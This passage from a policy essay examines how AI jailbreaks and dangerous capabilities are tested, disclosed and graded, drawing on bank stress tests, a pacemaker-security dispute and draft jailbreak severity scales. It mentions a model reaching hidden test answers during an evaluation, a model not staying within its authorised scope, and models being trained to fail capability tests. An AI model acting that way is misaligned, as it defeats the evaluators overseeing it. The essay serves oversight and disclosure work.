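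The rating also did not settle whether OpenAI would release Astra. Two days later OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and promised access to all paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The decision to release therefore depended on whether safeguards could keep those abilities from everyone else, the same question Anthropic and the government had disputed over Fable 5. An outsider checking that decision would need to know how OpenAI tested the safeguards and what failure rate it would accept.

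OpenAI's next decision was more cautious and even harder to foresee. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This finding was about the model's behaviour, whereas the framework's main thresholds concern capabilities. To predict the decision, an outsider would have needed to know how often the model exceeded its scope and what rate OpenAI would tolerate. The public learned of the decision from the press and cannot check whether the tests were faulty.

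Developers have a fair reason to keep some thresholds loose, because tests quickly become too easy for new models. A pass mark on ExploitBench, for example, would have been of little use once a model scored 100%. Developers can address this by publishing a new test and threshold before testing the next model, and keeping the old versions available so readers can see what changed.

### Gaming, and what to keep secret

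If testers publish everything, developers can prepare for the test instead of making their models safer. This danger is greater for tests of dangerous abilities than for ordinary contests such as ARC-AGI-3, where developers want a high score. A developer wants a low score on a test of whether its model can attack a hospital, and if it knew the exact tasks, it could train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact.

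This is a good reason to hide the test items (the particular tasks and their answers), but a much weaker reason to hide the method. A government can announce that it will test a model on 200 realistic hospital networks, describe how it will score each attempt and state what result will lead to a restriction, without showing anyone the networks. It can also let a review body see the items in confidence, and publish them once it stops using them. The classified benchmarking that Executive Order 14409 provides for is a harder case.

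ARC Prize already works roughly like this. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on semi-private games, alongside public recordings of the models playing demonstration games and the software used for the analysis. Hiding the games appears to make a difference, though the evidence here is a single remark. ARC Prize (2026) mentions that one leading entrant in its competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the official leaderboard.

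Testers also have to hide the items from the model, because keeping them from the developer doesn't help if the answers are on a computer the model can search. METR's tasks had hidden tests and answers, and Sol gained access to some of them during the evaluation.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Hiding a test's items does not help if knowing its method is enough to game it. The US Federal Reserve has been in a dispute over this problem for several years.

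The Fed runs an annual "stress test" to find out whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It writes an imaginary recession, called a scenario, and enters it into 21 models along with data from each bank. The models project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The results help set how much capital the bank must hold (broadly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do).

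The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes a bank's extra capital requirement as the fall in its capital ratio from the start of the test to the lowest point the models project, plus four quarters of planned dividends. A capital ratio is capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the imaginary recession and plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its extra requirement is 3.5%. A different model could have projected a low of 8% and raised the requirement to 4.5%, so a great deal of money depends on which model is used.

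The Fed told banks the stress-test scenario each year but described its models only in outline. Banking groups sued in December 2024. In a statement carried by Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they argued that the Fed was violating due process and the law on how federal agencies make rules. In May 2025, the Fed agreed to disclose the models and the two sides paused the case, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

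In October 2025 the Fed published the equations and coefficients of its stress test models, along with their assumptions, known limits and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed inviting public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, criticised the old system for limited transparency, large swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (quoted by Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). The Fed expected outside experts to find mistakes and banks to plan better.

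Fed governor Michael Barr opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He predicted that banks would buy more of the assets that the models treated as safer than they were. Banks could also make their balance sheets look better for the test, or take out temporary protection that they could not maintain in a real crisis. He noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He also warned that if many banks managed their risks with the Fed's models instead of their own, this "model monoculture" could lead them all to miss the same risks. The Fed could not withdraw the models once it had published them.

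Barr also thought that public comment would push requirements down, because banks complain about models that are too harsh but not about ones that are too lenient. He calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion if the Fed had used them in 2024 or 2025. The Fed argued that changes to its income model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. His calculation shows how much is at stake in the comments, but it isn't evidence that disclosure leads to gaming, because it concerns the content of the models.

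Because of the dispute, the Fed decided in early 2026 to keep banks' existing requirements until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments, as FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* explains. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted, because the requirements no longer reflected the banks' latest risks. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five public comments on the scenarios.

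The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Under the final rules, the Fed will average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. It expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). The Fed will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks a year and count the worse result, so banks gain less by preparing for only one. The banking groups dropped their lawsuit in December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). Nobody yet knows whether Barr is right about gaming, because the new models apply from the 2027 test.

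His argument is stronger for banks than for many AI tests. A bank's score comes from a formula that estimates losses in a hypothetical recession, so a bank that knows the formula can look for places where the estimate is too low. An AI test might instead count how often a model breaks into a realistic network it has never seen. A developer that knows this rule can lower the score only by making the model worse at breaking in or better at refusing, which is the purpose of the test. The rule is easier to exploit when the score is only a rough sign of danger, such as the number of refusals that contain certain words. Testers can therefore publish more of the method when the score measures the harm directly.

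Barr's worry about monoculture applies here too. If every developer prepares for the same published list of harms, dangers outside the list may get little attention. Governments could reduce this risk by letting evaluators run unannounced, exploratory tests alongside the published ones. If an exploratory test found something alarming, officials could briefly restrict the model while they wrote down a proper test and ran it.

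The Fed's timetable would be far too slow for AI, however. The Fed took eleven months to go from proposal to final rules, while only about ten weeks separated METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol from the launch of Astra. A government that consulted the public on each new model would still be reading the comments when the next one arrived. It would instead have to consult on the general method once or twice a year and apply the latest published version to every model released in between.

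## How can outsiders confirm a claimed vulnerability?

Publishing a method in advance helps people judge the tests a government plans. But the finding that led to Fable 5's suspension came from Amazon's researchers, and officials had about a day to decide whether to believe it. Later disputes may well begin the same way, when a researcher, customer or rival claims that a safeguard has failed and someone else has to check the claim.

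### Why an AI flaw is harder to confirm than a software bug

Security researchers have checked each other's bug reports for decades. The finder names the program, its version and the input that makes it fail, and anyone with that version can enter the same input and will usually see the same failure. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models raise problems of their own and need a disclosure process built for them.

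One problem is that the same request can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and most products then pick among the likely ones partly at random. An outsider who gets one refusal therefore hasn't refuted the claim, and even one harmful answer doesn't show whether the technique works nearly always or once in a thousand tries.

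The product can also change between the claim and the check. A researcher can keep an old copy of a program but not of a hosted model, and the developer can change the model or its filters without telling anyone. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's classifiers might change as the company learns from feedback, and they have already changed once. Testing Amazon's technique today will show how well the new classifier works, but not whether officials were right to worry in June.

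A product's name alone may not identify the system that was tested. AI developers say that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). People can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, with or without extended thinking. Yet most of the 12 reporting systems surveyed in *FLARE-AI* ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Testers of Fable 5 must also record which model wrote each answer, because Opus 4.8 answers instead when a classifier flags a request.

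Finally, someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. A program that crashes has plainly failed, but instructions for a weapon can look alarming and still be useless. It may take a specialist to tell. Specialists can also agree on what a model wrote but disagree about whether it should have written it. Moussouris thought the findings showed ordinary defensive work, while a White House official called the same findings "proof".

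### Repeating a test, reproducing it and using another method

The easiest check is for the original testers to repeat the test. A matching result shows that the first was not a fluke, but faulty equipment or grading would probably produce the same error again.

In a reproduction, a second party obtains the same finding from the same materials and method. This gives some protection against carelessness or dishonesty by the original testers, but much less against a mistake in the method, because the second party repeats it.

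Someone can also look for the same weakness by a different method. If one team finds by prompting a model that its filter misses a whole class of requests, and another team finds the same gap by examining the filter's logs, a fault in either method is an unlikely explanation. This is usually the strongest evidence of the three, but it takes longer to get, and a team that finds nothing may have chosen a worse method.

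People can easily mistake one kind of check for another, or think that checking one claim settles several. People made both mistakes in a dispute over heart implants in 2016 and 2017.

### The St. Jude Medical dispute

On 25 August 2016, the security firm MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that hackers could use St. Jude Medical's Merlin@home transmitters to attack the company's pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The transmitter sat by a patient's bed and sent data from the implant to the patient's doctor.

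Muddy Waters is a short-seller, meaning it borrows shares, sells them and makes money if it can buy them back for less. It had agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to NDTV. St. Jude's shares fell as much as 10% that day, as Pressman (2016) reports in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*.

Five days later, researchers at the University of Michigan challenged one part of the report. Muddy Waters had printed a screenshot of error messages as evidence that a "crash attack" had worked on a defibrillator. University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) explains that the same messages appear when the device's wires aren't connected to a heart. The team had produced them on a new, properly working defibrillator. Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, compared the claim to blaming hackers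 for an unplugged keyboard. "We're not saying the report is false," he added. "We're saying it's inconclusive."

St. Jude sued on 7 September. Its chief executive accused the defendants of frightening patients for profit and bypassing the established channels for reporting security problems (Fortune, 2016).

The defendants hired a security company, Bishop Fox, to check MedSec's work. *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (Livitt, 2016), written by the partner who led the work, describes four days of tests at MedSec's offices and another day in October. MedSec supplied every device. The team followed MedSec's instructions and did no research of its own. Livitt presents this as a way to stay impartial, but it also meant that the team would have repeated any mistake in MedSec's method. Matthew Green, a cryptographer on the team, disclosed in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on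 Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that lawyers for Muddy Waters had retained the team and that he was paid for his time.

The team reproduced most of the attacks it tried. It made a defibrillator deliver the kind of shock that doctors use to induce ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can lead to cardiac arrest. It also switched off all of a defibrillator's treatment functions and drained a battery. For one shock test, it used a different transmitter and defibrillator from those in MedSec's demonstration. Livitt also described a "backdoor", a secret code that let anyone who knew it send commands to an implant.

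Livitt, the defendants' own expert, could not settle the claim about the crash attack, which Michigan had doubted. One attempt on a defibrillator had no effect. After two others the defibrillator stopped responding for a time, and a pacemaker lost radio contact for about ten days. Livitt wrote that he did not have enough evidence to say whether such attacks could leave an implant permanently useless, a conclusion close to Michigan's "inconclusive".

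The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced its conclusions on 9 January 2017. Payne (2017) reprints the notice in *Class 1 Recall*. The FDA confirmed that someone could alter a Merlin@home transmitter and use it to change the commands to a patient's implant, which could drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. It knew of no patients harmed this way, and it judged that the transmitter's benefits outweighed the risk. The notice did not mention the crash attack. St. Jude released a software patch the same day.

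ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled security flaws in industrial and medical equipment, credited MedSec with finding a flaw in the transmitter. ICS-CERT's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) also reports that St. Jude had validated the flaw and that an outside firm had checked the repair. According to RAPS, a society for medical regulation specialists, MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, replied that serious flaws remained.

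Later events supported her. ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), published that August after Abbott had bought St. Jude, credits MedSec with finding three more flaws. One let a nearby attacker send commands to a pacemaker, and another let an attacker run down its battery. BioSpace (2017) reports that the resulting recall covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients could keep their implants and have a doctor update the software, although Abbott warned that the update carried a risk of malfunction.

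A security assessment that St. Jude commissioned in 2014 had already identified a "hardcoded universal unlock code" as an exploitable hazard, according to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), but the company did not count the code as a hazard in its own risk estimates. This appears to be the backdoor that Livitt described. If it is, two separate teams found the same weakness two years apart, and St. Jude had the first team's finding when it sued over the second team's.

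MedSec's financial motive was a good reason to check its claims, but most of those that others checked held up. Michigan's objection was also sound, though it concerned only one of several claims. The FDA took four and a half months to confirm the central claim, far longer than officials spent on Fable 5. An official who has to act sooner can still ask which claims someone has reproduced, and on whose equipment.

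### What a checkable claim contains

Although Livitt was working for one side, he left a good record. He gave the software version of each transmitter, the steps his team followed, and the attempts that failed. He removed the most dangerous technical details and offered to give them to the court if a judge ordered it. A claim that someone has jailbroken an AI model needs a similar package of evidence:

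| Contents of the package | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Frozen versions of the model and its safeguards | Otherwise the checker may be testing a different product |
| All settings, including the access route, tools and reasoning effort | Any of them can change the answer |
| The number of attempts, including failures | Ten successes could come from ten tries or ten thousand |
| Full prompts and outputs, under restricted access | A summary can leave out refusals, errors or the tester's own help |
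| The grading rule and the names of the graders | Two graders can read the same answer differently |
| The same test on baseline models | Without it, nobody can tell whether there is any capability gain |

Only the developer can supply the frozen versions of a hosted model. A government that wants these claims to be checkable would therefore have to require developers to keep a working copy of the model and its filters from the day a serious report arrives until any dispute is over. Keeping old versions running takes computing power that the developer could use for customers. But without such a rule, a developer can make a claim impossible to check by fixing the flaw, even in good faith.

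The outputs need more protection than the rest of the package. If a model really has produced instructions for a chemical weapon, copying them to a dozen reviewers increases the danger. A few vetted specialists could instead read them on a secure computer and publish their grades. They should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, because someone who expects Fable 5 to be dangerous may grade its answers more harshly than those of an older model. At least two people should grade each answer separately and report how often they agreed.

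Few people who find a flaw by chance will put all of this together. Longpre and colleagues found that people reporting flaws wanted short forms, while those receiving the reports wanted detail. Existing forms range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A first report can reasonably be short. The full package is necessary when a government wants to restrict a model for more than a few days based on the claim.

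### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a technique succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. Its estimated success rate is 30%, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

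| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

UK AISI has reported 3 successes in 10 attempts and 6 in 10 on one cyber range, a simulated network on which a model practises an attack. There may be a real difference, but these results do not by themselves show one, because if the true success rate were the same both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. They would also need to try other simulated networks before saying anything general.

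Too few attempts can also make a true claim look false. If a technique works 5% of the time, a checker who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. The checker needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A government that asked a laboratory to test a technique in an afternoon could easily get the wrong answer.

Enough failed attempts can show that a technique rarely works, but no number of them can prove that it never does. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers who see no success in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

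The same calculation applies to a developer's claims about its safeguards. To show with 95% confidence that its filter blocks more than 99% of attempts, a developer needs about 300 attempts with no failures, or about 470 with one. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier may rest on many more attempts, but the company did not publish the number.

A filter with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt can still let a persistent attacker through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Raising the filter's success rate to 99.9% would lower that chance to about 10%.

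The 63% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and real attempts seldom are. An attacker who sends the same blocked request 100 times may get nowhere, while one who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63% chance of success. A developer can also close an account after the first few suspicious requests. The figure is best read as a warning against assuming that a 99% filter will stop every attack.

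One success in 100 attempts matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. A hacker can run 100 attack programs and keep the one that works, whereas someone with 100 recipes for a poison may have no safe way to find the correct one. Under Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks, a technique similarly scores lower for capability gain if the user needs expertise to pick out the useful answers. Checkers should therefore publish the success rate and describe how hard it would be for an attacker to recognise a success.

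### How a report reaches someone who can check it

Amazon told Anthropic what it had found, and its chief executive then told officials by phone. Neither step required anyone outside those organisations to reproduce the finding. Software security has a more orderly system called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the maker gets a limited time to fix it, and the finder then publishes the finding.

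The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between in this system since 1988. It receives reports, contacts every company whose products share the flaw, helps arrange repairs and then publishes an advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, stress that no single company can bury a finding under this arrangement. That would have mattered in the St. Jude case, where the unlock code remained in place after a private warning to the company in 2014.

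A go-between is especially useful for AI because the same flaw often affects several companies' models, which Stanford HAI attributes to similar training data or designs. Someone who reports a flaw to only one developer leaves the others exposed and misses a chance to learn whether other models share it.

On 1 July 2026, a group of university researchers and others released FLARE-AI, an open-source website that extends this system to AI. The finder answers a few questions that sort the report, fills in up to 30 fields, six of them required, and chooses who should receive the report. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose specialists review the report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that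 everyone discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, call FLARE-AI a demo and acknowledge that it delivers reports to only a few organisations so far. A delivered claim still has to be confirmed. To rerun the test, CERT/CC's specialists would need the developer to give them the version of the model that the finder used.

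After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in the model. Anyone who finds one can submit it through HackerOne, a company that manages such reports for other firms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They are not paid. An outsider can therefore ask a second laboratory to reproduce a finding submitted through this channel.

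Jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons go through much more closed programmes. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could make GPT-5.5 answer five dangerous biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to apply, and its non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants in Anthropic's programme for these jailbreaks may not disclose them without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Anthropic judges the submissions itself, using an internal marking scheme.

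Most other large developers offer even less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

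### Confidentiality and its critics

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw, criminals can use it. Jailbreaks may also take longer to fix than ordinary bugs. Google gives this as its reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, which it says take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix. If a jailbreak has produced instructions for a weapon, those instructions remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the technique.

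Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the first of these reasons but argue that it justifies delaying disclosure, not preventing it permanently. They reject Google's argument because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Under their proposal, non-disclosure agreements could cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers immediately.

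Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks himself, so both have an interest in better terms for testers. Both also have direct experience of reporting flaws to developers, and their proposal would keep the most dangerous details secret. They suspect that Anthropic opened its cyber channel because the government had suspended Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are safer to discuss than biological ones. The timing fits that explanation. But a company can fix its software after a hacking technique becomes public faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. That difference supports stricter control of biological outputs. It is a weaker argument for hiding how many jailbreaks researchers have found or how long the developer took to fix them.

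The broadest confidentiality agreements also hinder reproduction. A researcher who has promised to keep every prompt, answer and finding secret cannot share them with a second laboratory, so only the developer can confirm the result. If the developer rejects the finding, the researcher cannot show anyone else the evidence. An exception for one trusted outside body, such as CERT/CC, would let somebody else rerun the test without making the technique public.

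## How serious must a flaw be, and how fast must someone act?

After a second party confirms a jailbreak, someone must decide how to respond. If every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic says, officials cannot suspend a model every time someone finds one. They need a way to separate jailbreaks that require a shutdown from those a developer can fix while the model stays in use. In June 2026, neither officials nor the industry had agreed on one.

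### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so if "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

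The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
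| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at manipulating language models. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code, but only for someone who has spent months learning to steer the model, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

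The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time. Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The grader may then use judgement to raise that level but never to lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

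If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. A grader who found Amazon's examples too easy would want harder tests before accepting that rating. With the scale, officials and Anthropic would have known on Friday afternoon which test they needed to run, although the scale would not have settled the disagreement.

The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from calculating "high" and announcing "medium". It does less to stop a developer from scoring capability gain at 1 instead of 2, and scoring involves most of the judgement. The draft is also unclear on whether a grader can raise a jailbreak above CJS-0 once scoring has stopped there.

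### The same answer, years apart

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software component Log4j that became public in December 2021. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that the flaw let hackers run almost any code on an affected system, and that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools and models can already do, so the same output can score differently at different times. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If someone gets the same answer from a jailbroken model today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

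Log4Shell itself has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. The two ratings don't conflict, because CVSS measures how badly the flaw could damage a system that still has it, while the CJS scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

The Log4j example favours a moving baseline because defenders caught up too. Companies could install a repaired version and scan for copies they had missed, so telling someone about the flaw did become less dangerous. But a capability gain can also drop to zero because five rival models have learned to do the same dangerous thing. The score is then just as low, even though the danger has spread.

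### A second version from the Frontier Model Forum

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The grader rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines these into a final rating from low to critical. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

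The forum gives a jailbreak its top rating of 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. A jailbreak gets a 3 for scope if it works, without being redesigned, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious software. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that gets a zero for capability gain, but through its ordinary policies and security practices.

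Adding up ratings can understate how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose one jailbreak unlocks a model's full hacking ability (3), but works on only one target, needs constant expert steering and is extremely hard to find (0 for each). Another helps attackers only slightly (1), but is broad, easy to use and public (3 for each). Addition gives the first jailbreak 3 points and the second 10, even if the first one's only target is a power grid. Tom's Hardware reports that the forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other ratings, which should reduce this problem. Anthropic's draft relies on the grader to notice the problem and raise the level.

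The forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. It invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. The forum's membership makes wide adoption plausible, but helping to found a standards body does not commit a company to suspending a model when a rating reaches a certain level.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different measure of severity, a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak scores higher if it works on every company's model, regardless of what attackers could already do. On a scale whose baseline moves with what attackers can already do, this could lower the score, because an attacker blocked by one company could go to another. Two competent graders using different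 scales could therefore give a minister opposite assessments of the same jailbreak.

### Would different graders agree?

Software security has graded flaws this way for decades. CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026) explains that security teams use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first. For a basic score, the grader answers set questions about whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet, whether the attack needs a password or a mistake by a user, and how badly the attack would affect the system's secrecy, accuracy and availability. A published formula turns the answers into a score from 0.0 to 10.0. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

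Graders often disagree, even when they use fixed questions and a formula. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently for very common types of flaw. When the researchers later asked 59 of them to grade the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. Most participants knew about CVSS's problems but still found it useful.

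The study doesn't show how well people would agree on jailbreaks, but there are reasons to expect less agreement. Whether an attack needs a password is a fact about one program, but to judge capability gain, a grader must know what every other available tool can do. Mistakes would also matter more on the CJS scale, because each level is several times as serious as the last. Before any government ties a suspension to a level, several teams should independently grade the same past jailbreaks and publish how often they agree. If they often differ by a level, the government should treat a single team's grade as a range.

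Even graders who agree may not know enough about how people use the model. Kumari relays Microsoft's view that severity depends on consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not on the technique alone. A jailbreak of a chatbot produces text, but the same jailbreak of an agent that can read a hospital's records could expose patients' data. CVSS lets each organisation adjust a score for its own systems. A government would need to adjust similarly for how many users a model has and what it is connected to.

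### Does a moving baseline hide rising risk?

The chief objection to measuring capability gain against other models is that total risk can keep growing while each measured gain stays small. Suppose a regulator tests models on 100 difficult software flaws and restricts any model that finds at least 10 more than the best available model. The best model today finds 10. If each new model finds 8 more than the last, the tenth will find 90, and the regulator will not have restricted any of them.

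Anthropic also uses this kind of baseline to decide what Fable 5 may do in ordinary use. It wants the model's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and it treats finding the rest as low-risk. When a rival model becomes able to find more dangerous vulnerabilities, this standard allows Fable 5 to help find them too. The rival's developer could use the same reasoning to loosen its own limits when Fable 5 improves.

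A poorly protected model makes this worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports tests of four models by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs. The testers spent $58 developing an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field they tried, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if any existed. If "existing tools" include a model that anyone can jailbreak for $24, one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in other developers' models.

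Developers have known about this difficulty for some time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from shared industry practice. The forum has since chosen a moving baseline for jailbreaks, so a jailbreak scored zero in 2028 may be far more capable than one scored zero in 2026.

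The objection has a good answer when the decision is whether to suspend one model, because suspension prevents only the harm that would not happen without that model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere for $24, suspending Fable 5 takes a tool from its legitimate users and barely hinders attackers. A regulator in that position should start with the model that is cheapest to break.

The reply fails for decisions about the whole industry, which depend on the rise in total risk. For each serious jailbreak or new model, a regulator can publish both its gain over what is available now and its gain over a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in January 2025. The regulator would use the first figure to decide whether to suspend a single model. If the second figure passed a published limit, every developer with a similar model would have to strengthen its safeguards. In the example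 above, a limit of 50 extra flaws would take effect at the seventh new model.

Either figure can mislead if testers compare only what models write. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should rely less on benchmarks and red-teaming and measure how much AI adds to what a person can already do. For a cyber jailbreak, that could mean giving some security specialists the jailbroken model and others the best existing tools, then comparing how far each group gets. This would be better evidence than two models' answers to the same prompt, but recruiting enough specialists would take weeks. In an emergency, officials will have to start by comparing the models' answers and treat the result as provisional.

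### Can developers grade their own flaws?

A developer usually rates the severity of jailbreaks in its own models, and it has reasons to rate them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside red-teaming, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Fear of lawsuits may have the same effect, because a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report, from Gleave's experience testing models before release, that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs. They add that a flaw to which one company gives its highest severity rating might barely concern another.

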